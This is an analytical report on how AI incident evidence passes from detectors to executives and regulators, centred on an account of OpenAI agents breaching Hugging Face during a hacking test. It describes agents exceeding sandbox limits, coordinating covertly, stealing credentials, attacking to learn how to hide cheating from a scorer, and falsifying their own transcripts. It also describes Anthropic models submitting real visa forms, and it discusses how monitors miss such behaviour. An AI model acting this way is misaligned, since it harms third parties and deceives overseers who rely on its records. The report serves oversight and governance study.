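# The technical literacy gap between people who judge AI incidents and people who detect them

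## Who detects AI incidents, who judges them, and what passes between them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operators set. Many recent incidents involve AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run programs, use websites and send messages for hours with little supervision. In October 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead.

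Detectors build or run the systems that notice AI misbehaviour, and most of them are engineers or security staff. Reviewers decide what an alert or incident means and what follows from it, without having built or run those systems. They include risk officers, company lawyers, executives, board members, auditors and state officials. The technical literacy gap is the difference between what reviewers understand and what they would need to understand to weigh the evidence. It matters because reviewers hold most of the power. An engineer can stop one test, but only an executive can shelve a model and only a regulator can open an investigation.

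### The path of an alert

In an invented case, a company is testing an agent on a long software task, and the agent is allowed to reach only an internal server that supplies software packages. At two in the morning, it finds a password in an old file and uses it to get to an outside website. OpenAI has described how information about such an event would now pass through its organisation, in a technical report on the July 2026 intrusion in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

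Detection starts with a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. The monitor is often an AI model. OpenAI's monitors examine the agent's available reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar conduct. They can only flag problems in work they are connected to. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on internal coding and much less on research workloads. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

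A monitor typically condenses what it reads into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. An engineer chose that threshold earlier, trading missed incidents against false alarms, and reviewers don't see an event that scores even slightly below it. The score also comes without an explanation, so a reviewer can't tell from a 0.91 whether the monitor reacted to the stolen password or to a harmless code comment containing the word "password".

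OpenAI then sends the alert to security and research staff, aiming to notify them within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people on call may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call engineer may well be the last person in the chain to read much of the transcript, the record of the agent's instructions, writing and actions during the task. The engineer passes on a ticket, a few lines in a tracking system: "Agent used found credential, outbound traffic, run paused." The ticket leaves out the forty minutes the agent spent trying permitted routes and the engineer's suspicion that somebody planted the password as part of the test.

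A cross-team review then finishes the triage that the on-call engineer began, sorting alerts into those to dismiss, watch or pass upward. OpenAI concluded from the July intrusion that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams, including alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. A new protocol is to specify which teams must take part and who may decide to pause work, isolate systems, tell affected parties or restore service. The reviewers produce a summary of perhaps a page, which can easily omit their disagreements. If the security engineer thinks the agent exploited a sloppy configuration, but the alignment researcher thinks its written reasoning shows it knew the rule, the summary will probably read "unauthorised access, contained".

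Executives and directors work from that page, or from a slide based on it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. A director at the end of this chain relies on the choices of three or four people he or she may never meet. Leaders much closer to the evidence than any board member can also miss its significance. In early July 2026, OpenAI's responders found and repaired a compromised server, but the significance of the agents' messages to one another was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

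An outside authority usually sees the least of an incident. California's law requires four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The authority therefore receives a paragraph instead of a night's transcript, quite possibly drafted by a lawyer, who has a motive to leave out detail. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

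Some incidents are instead reported to the company by outsiders. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public has learned of recent cases through independent research, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that companies set up channels for reports from affected third parties. In such cases, a lawyer or press officer may have the complaint before any engineer has found the matching transcript.

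### What a reviewer may see

A reviewer who asks for more than the summary can get several kinds of evidence. The alert shows only that a score passed a threshold, which is a reason to look further. The transcript contains much more, but it is long, and most reviewers will read an excerpt that somebody else selected. It often includes a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. Because this is in ordinary English, a reader without technical training can follow it, and can easily mistake it for a confession or an alibi. But the chain of thought is text the model generated, not a record of the computation behind the act, so it may omit something the model acted on.

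Servers and networks automatically keep system logs, which record events such as log-ins, file changes and connections. These logs offer a check on an agent's chain of thought because the agent does not ordinarily write them. But an agent that has gained administrator rights may be able to alter them, which is one reason to want tamper-resistant logs. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for such logs.

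A forensic reconstruction joins logs, transcripts and leftover files into a timeline after the event. The blogger Dubach, citing Hugging Face's own timeline, reports that investigators of the July intrusion recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. No director will read 17,600 entries, so even with a reconstruction, directors rely on someone else's selection. The count also omits any actions that left no trace. Dubach similarly warns that although Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped, this does not show that the agents lacked the access to make one, or that they touched nothing else.

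### The five questions

Reviewers have to decide from this evidence whether the incident is real, how serious it is, whether activity must stop, whether anyone must report it, and whether the repair has removed the cause.

Whether an incident is real depends partly on the definition. NIST defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. An action does not count as a control incident in its own right if an adversary directed it, for instance through prompt injection, which can involve hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The two kinds of event can look identical from the outside. Telling them apart requires checking the transcript for what the agent had read before it acted, which a reviewer with only the ticket cannot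 do. NIST also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Judging a near-miss requires estimating how close it came to being an incident, which no log records.

Companies do not yet share a scale for how serious an AI incident is. NIST advises them to set their own criteria and severity scores, and lists incident severity scores among areas for future work. OpenAI's technical report described its severity-based triggers for escalation as still in development. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September 2026 the company unveiled a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers intended, alongside six further incidents. Until companies share a scale, reviewers can't assume that "severity two" means the same thing at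 two companies.

The decision to stop comes early, when there is the least evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The person deciding needs little technical knowledge, because they only have to recognise that nobody can yet rule the alert out. The rule works less well if false alarms are so common that staff learn to rule alerts out quickly.

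Whether the cause is gone is probably the hardest of the five for an outsider to judge. NIST advises companies to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. In the invented case, the cause might be the old password, a gap in the network rules, or training that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available means. A reviewer who hears that the company has revoked the password learns only about the first of these.

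### Outside authorities and their deadlines

Whether a company must report an incident depends on where it operates. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the American and European rules as of the end of November 2026. No US federal statute clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test, so any duty to report comes mostly from state law.

| Regime | Status, early December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
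|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
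| European Union, AI Act | In force | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal process | Voluntary guidance; reporting system under construction | NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA | No fixed period; the White House task force demands immediate disclosure |

The laws' definitions matter more than their deadlines. All three state laws cover "critical safety incidents" and define them in essentially the same narrow way. By Fischer and Presta's account, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not reach their threshold for mandatory reporting. In practice, the company makes the first legal judgement, which is whether an event qualifies. The state sees the company's reasoning only if the company concludes that it has to report.

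Members of the public, as well as developers, can file confidential reports through the portal run by California's emergency office, according to the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports but lets it choose which public reports to review. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the triage of incident information among the design choices the state faces in carrying out the law, and note that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. An official who doubts a company's report may therefore have to ask the people who wrote it follow-up questions.

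OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required a report. The law defines a serious incident by harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's statement that this definition includes cybersecurity breaches is not binding. According to GovAI, the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation.

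California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer can meet it even if weak monitoring delays discovery. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish the time of the event from the times of detection and notice. Had the tip been a reportable incident in California, Anthropic might well have met the deadline, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

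The drawback of early notice is that the evidence is still preliminary. After one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation was complete. A 72-hour rule forces companies to report at that early stage, so officials in New York and Illinois will often judge a first account that the company expects to revise.

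The federal process began when the visa applications prompted the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to tell companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On 15 October 2026 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the system through which laboratories warn the government, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). NIST and its partner agencies published their voluntary practices the next day.

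In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, which are a separate class of event (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Staff at the NIST centre that co-wrote the guidance have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises doubts about their independence. In early December the laboratories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which will add another set of reviewers to the path. Six companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which also reports the auditor agreement.

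### Three levels of technical literacy

"Technical literacy" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about whether reviewers have enough of it often run them together.

The most basic level of technical literacy is vocabulary. A reviewer at this level knows what a sandbox (a sealed environment for running an agent) and a chain of thought are, and can follow a briefing without stopping it every minute. A short course could probably teach most of this vocabulary, which is useful but does not help a reviewer notice that a briefing is wrong.

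A more demanding level of literacy is knowing how a piece of evidence could be wrong. Suppose the summary of the overnight case states that the monitor reviewed the whole run and that the agent's reasoning showed no intent to evade controls. A reviewer at this level would ask whether the monitor had access to every tool the agent used, who chose the quoted passages, whether the network logs match them, and how often the monitor fails to flag runs in which an agent does evade controls. Asking these questions does not require writing code, but it does require some idea of how monitors and transcripts fail, which a glossary will not provide.

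The most demanding level is being able to produce the evidence by building the monitor, querying the logs, rerunning the agent or piecing together the timeline. Detectors work at this level, at least within their own specialty. A security engineer who can reconstruct an intrusion from server logs may have no skill in judging whether a model's chain of thought is a reliable guide to its behaviour, so technical staff can also have a literacy gap when they review incidents.

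Few studies have tested any of this on people who review AI incidents. Most of the research concerns courts, cockpits and clinics, which differ from incident review in ways that affect how well the findings apply. In court, opposing parties have a reason to expose flaws in each other's experts, and a judge may have months to decide. In an AI incident, the company usually supplies the evidence, the interpretation and the expert, and the reviewer may have only hours. A pilot trains on one type of aircraft, watches the instruments directly and often learns within minutes whether a decision was right. An executive reads other people's accounts of what an agent did, and both the agent and its monitor may be different within months. A radiologist reads thousands of scans, and for many of them a biopsy eventually shows whether the reading was right. Serious AI incidents are too few and too varied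 to give reviewers that kind of practice, and sometimes nobody establishes why the agent acted as it did.

The system under suspicion also wrote some of the evidence. Courts are used to witnesses who give misleading accounts, but lawyers can cross-examine them. An engineer who reruns an agent may not see the same behaviour again because, as NIST notes, agents are nondeterministic. Because of these differences, the older research is more informative about executives if it shows judges doing badly. If judges miss flaws in scientific evidence even when an opposing expert points them out, an executive with no opposing expert is unlikely to do better, but if judges do well, it is much less clear that the executive will.

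## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their ability to hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198.

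The attack came more than six weeks after people at OpenAI first saw the behaviour behind it. Most of what follows about the company's decisions comes from its own technical report of 26 August. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Outside researchers published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), but they did not examine how the company responded.

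### Three warnings, from May to July

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages. The first note asked for a missing file. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not permitted. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using this message board and instances of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say in its report which team this was, whether it told the security staff, or whether anyone considered if the sighting required a decision. The team had seen both elements of the July attack, since agents were cooperating when OpenAI meant them to work alone and had a route to the internet.

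The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted responders to scanning activity inside the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and correctly worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. One plausible reason is that the test was meant to make agents hack, so the responders could attribute traffic that looked like hacking to the test. But that would explain only attacks on the assigned target, and the responders had also found agents trading information and moving across OpenAI's own network. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before, which was worse, and the responders apparently missed it. The agents kept using those rights until 4 July.

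Late that day, the volume of agent activity knocked the server out, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt it, blocked the weak points and told its maker about the flaw. As a response to a compromised machine, this was quick and fairly thorough.

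The response leaders who missed the significance of the agents' messages did not know that the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why this information had not reached them.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had closed the hole that gave agents administrator rights, and the rebuilt server held none of their old messages. But the repairs did not change the agents' habits, and a model that has learned to look for other agents does not need the old board to do so. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack during the weeks when the board and the internet route were open. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended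 means.

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### The intrusion, and how OpenAI learned of it

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own programs on 41 of its servers, take full control of at least one machine and copy four private code repositories.

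Nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack while it was happening. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert even the researchers running the test. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including some that were coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but they don't know why, so the interruption is not evidence that anyone had noticed the attack.

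Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then, some people at OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server less than two weeks earlier and that the company had since restarted the hacking tests. Evidently none of them connected this with Hugging Face's announcement, or none of them was able to say so.

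At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store, including credentials for the security tool. OpenAI says nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

Responders connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. They had found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. This match between the two companies' records confirmed the connection, and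 OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### What outside experts could establish

OpenAI let in three investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Few reviewers of an AI incident are likely to be better qualified. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

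For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, including some they already had, from a broader search for any agent that used the main message board. The extra material led them to expand and revise their report considerably. Until the third visit, they had also thought that "PHASEONE", a central name that appeared throughout the messages, was a phase of some project. They explain in a footnote that it usually meant the agent that organised much of the work. An executive who reads a two-page excerpt has little chance of catching a mistake like that.

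Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because the agents believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI instead describes agents that tried to steal solutions to the test, though according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could already produce the right answers within hours of meeting on the board. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in those answers. The motive matters to a reviewer because breaking into a company to learn how to hide cheating is closer to deception than stealing an answer sheet is.

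Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not human readers. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes, which would by design be harder to see. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it handed over, unless OpenAI and the investigators were referring to different records, which a careful reviewer would want to check.

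Three people had six days to examine this material, which was too much for them to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The three delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked samples by hand but had to defer to it on much of the rest. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied. Wijk and colleagues believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

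The agreed scope was a bigger limitation for anyone interested in human judgement. The period under study opened on 26 June, but almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's own investigation. As a result, the investigators could say a lot about why agents joined the attack, but nothing about why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

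OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 to be published. The investigators say that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

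### How California and the EU treated the incident

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident fell below California's reporting threshold. The legal definition is open to argument, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each element of it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

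KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They argue that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so deception during the test might still count, but they could not tell in July whether the agents had hidden anything. They considered the catastrophe element the hardest to satisfy, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also object to the rule's design, because an official often needs the details of an incident to know whether it qualifies, and the report is meant to supply those details.

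The evidence on tampering reached the public on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke. It would have raised the question of whether preparing to fool a scorer that OpenAI never used amounts to deceiving OpenAI, which takes some technical understanding to answer. But the catastrophe element would still have applied. An official could reasonably have given Snow's answer after understanding every transcript or without reading any, so we can infer very little from the decision about how well California's officials understood the incident.

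California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and fifteen states had told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These inquiries can in principle cover the internal decisions that the METR and Redwood investigators agreed not to examine.

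The EU is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The AI Office was dissatisfied with the documents both companies had volunteered, so it used the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August to send them formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this from an earlier Euronews report. According to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the Office's first requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Asking for more is sensible when a reviewer can't tell whether a summary is complete, but the Office needs someone who can judge the answers.

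Like Fischer and Presta, Küsters doubts that OpenAI had to report the incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that the AI Act probably doesn't apply because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act does cover this incident but warns that it may not cover future ones. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, but about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If the duty to report depends on a model being on the market, the legal answer may depend on what those agents did, which only someone able to read the transcripts could determine.

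In a related case, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI filed after its agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months, although the Commission would not say when it filed. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, called "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

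### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Technical staff judged the June alert, and they understood the mechanics of what they saw. The record therefore only weakly supports the explanation that executives could not understand their engineers.

The gap may instead have been between security and alignment specialists. The July response dealt with how the intruder got in and whether the hole was closed, which are the questions a security team asks about a break-in. An alignment researcher would probably have asked why agents with separate tasks were working together, and whether they would do it again on a clean server. OpenAI's own conclusion that such incidents need several kinds of specialist fits this explanation. But its report doesn't identify who took part in either response or which team saw the board in May. If that team included alignment researchers, having the right expertise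 was not enough.

OpenAI had not connected its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests. It says its present system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, but the company ran the check on an incident it already understood, and it gives no figure for false alarms. Küsters similarly objects that spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising a usable alert across millions of them. More importantly, the lack of monitors can explain the silence between 8 and 19 July but not the decision in June, when people received an alert and investigated it. At most, the June responders had poorer evidence than they might have had, because no monitor was drawing their attention to the agents' written reasoning.

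Two more ordinary explanations also fit: a failed handover, since the leaders did not know in July what the responders had learned in June, and reluctance to interrupt the work. Calvin complains that OpenAI saw red flags and "continued business as usual", which would be a failure of will more than of understanding. Nothing OpenAI has published rules this out. The June advice treated continuing as the default, and the company's later 30-minute pause rule reverses that default.

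Hindsight may make all of these judgements look worse than they were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff handled that summer that came to nothing. The June advice was careless if there were only two, but it may have been reasonable if there were two hundred. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then the responders had proof that agents had taken over a server.

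### Anthropic's disclosure in October

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were much smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The second group includes the 20 incomplete visa applications. One was from May and nineteen were from August, and the State Department had processed none of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

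A lawyer or an official can see what is wrong with filing a false visa application without technical training, but directory entries on a package server mean nothing to most people. This may partly explain why the visa filing, the smaller event, drew such a sharp response from the White House's task force, which called disclosure "not optional", according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*.

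Even so, in both cases the intended way of finishing a task did not work, and the model found another outside its limits. Anthropic considers these events significantly less severe, for both alignment and security, than the break-ins it reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers can see for themselves that the direct harm was minimal, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the behaviour implies about the model.

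## Three older cases: the Post Office, the Boeing 737 MAX and U.S. Bank

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion does not show whether the people who let its tests continue lacked knowledge, information or the will to stop them. Three older failures, none involving AI agents, are easier to diagnose because courts, inquiries and regulators later obtained the internal documents. In all three, people had to decide how much to trust a computer system they had not built.

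### Horizon and the trial of Seema Misra

Fujitsu built Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office began using in its branches in the late 1990s. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch was liable for the difference and might face prosecution. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Courts had convicted only 90 in the previous eleven years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996. The increase could mean that Horizon was exposing thefts that would once have gone unnoticed or that it was producing false shortfalls, and nobody could tell which without evidence about the software itself.

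English law made that evidence hard to get. A 1984 statute had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its output. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, an official law reform body, as Computer Weekly explains. Courts then presumed that "a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Defendants could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records needed to do so. Mason's *Regina v Seema Misra* (2015) points out that a defendant had to persuade a judge that such records were relevant without knowing what records existed or how the connected systems worked.

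Seema Misra ran the branch in West Byfleet, south-west of London. In January 2008 an audit found about £77,600 missing. She admitted false accounting to hide the gap but denied theft. She first blamed her staff. The day before her trial was due to start in June 2009, she read a *Computer Weekly* article about Horizon's faults, and the court postponed the trial so that she could raise them. As far as Mason can tell, her first lawyers had not considered that the software might be wrong.

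At the trial in October 2010, the main technical evidence came from Gareth Jenkins, Fujitsu's system architect. He had analysed just under half a million transactions from the branch. He found two small events resembling a known bug and no other sign of malfunction, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Briefing Note on Trial Transcripts in R v Seema Misra*, which a Post Office solicitor wrote in 2019. The bug, first identified at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could record cash leaving one part of a branch's accounts without recording its arrival in another. Staff who repeated the transfer to correct the error made it worse.

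The defence's expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, suggested that Horizon's screens might have led staff to enter wrong figures, that the software might have mishandled transactions, or that other systems might have fed it bad data. He could not properly test any of these ideas. He never got to examine Fujitsu's defect logs or requests for changes to the software, and the Post Office's side prevented him from running his own tests of the screens. What he did receive often came late and in pieces. At a hearing in May 2010, a judge called his proposal for 42 hours of work on the central system a complete waste of public money, according to the prosecution's note in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010* (2010). The judges resolved every dispute over disclosure in the prosecution's favour, and the case ended in a prison sentence.

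Some of the prosecution's reasoning was poor. Its barrister, Warwick Tatford, told the jury that Horizon was "robust" and that Misra would have noticed a computer problem from the screen or the printouts. He also argued that the branch's previous owner had used Horizon without trouble, which later proved untrue. McLachlan replied that other people could use the system without it having worked perfectly for them. The fault behind the Callendar Square bug had existed since 1998, and nobody had found it until that branch hit it. Jurors need no training in software to follow this point, but McLachlan had no comparable fault from West Byfleet to show them. The jury convicted Misra unanimously, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison.

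The prosecution also relied on an expert, Gareth Jenkins, who worked for Fujitsu, the company whose product was in question. In *Memo from Jarnail A Singh to Gareth Jenkins*, Singh (2010), the Post Office's lawyer, called Jenkins "our Horizon Expert" and told him to meet McLachlan to address and rebut McLachlan's concerns. Singh also asked for the "shortest span" of transaction logs that would be sufficient, an instruction Tatford later called "disastrous", as The Independent reported. Tatford told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he had repeatedly wondered whether he should have insisted on an independent expert for the prosecution. Jenkins denies misleading the jury. He was under police investigation on suspicion of perjury when questioners at the inquiry put it to him that Fujitsu's log of known errors had thousands of entries, and he said he did not know how many there were,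 according to ITV News' *Ex-Fujitsu engineer denies hiding Horizon issues at trial* (2024).

### The 2019 judgment and the presumption today

Nine years after Misra's conviction, 555 sub-postmasters had a very different hearing in the High Court. The court sat for twelve days in March and April 2019, and the hearings continued after that. Each side had four barristers and its own expert, and both experts could search Fujitsu's records of known errors. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust".

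Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), the barristers who won the case, stress in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* the need for a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual witnesses. That is true, but Misra's defence could not have followed the advice. McLachlan had the expertise and still could not say whether Horizon had caused her losses. Better-informed lawyers might have raised the software earlier and challenged Tatford's inferences more sharply, but they would still have needed the error logs.

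The two hearings differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure. Fraser came from the court that handles technology disputes, and his experience may have helped, though a single judgment is much weaker evidence about specialist judges than statistics from many cases. He was also examining the whole system, whereas Misra's jury had to decide about one branch. Misra should have had the easier task in one respect, because her jury had to be sure that she was guilty, while Fraser only had to decide which account was more probable. The presumption about computers and the refusals of disclosure took away much of that advantage.

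Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024, but the presumption remains. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025 and had not posted an outcome on its website by September 2026. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry the presumption was "increasingly unfit". Mason has called for a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers.

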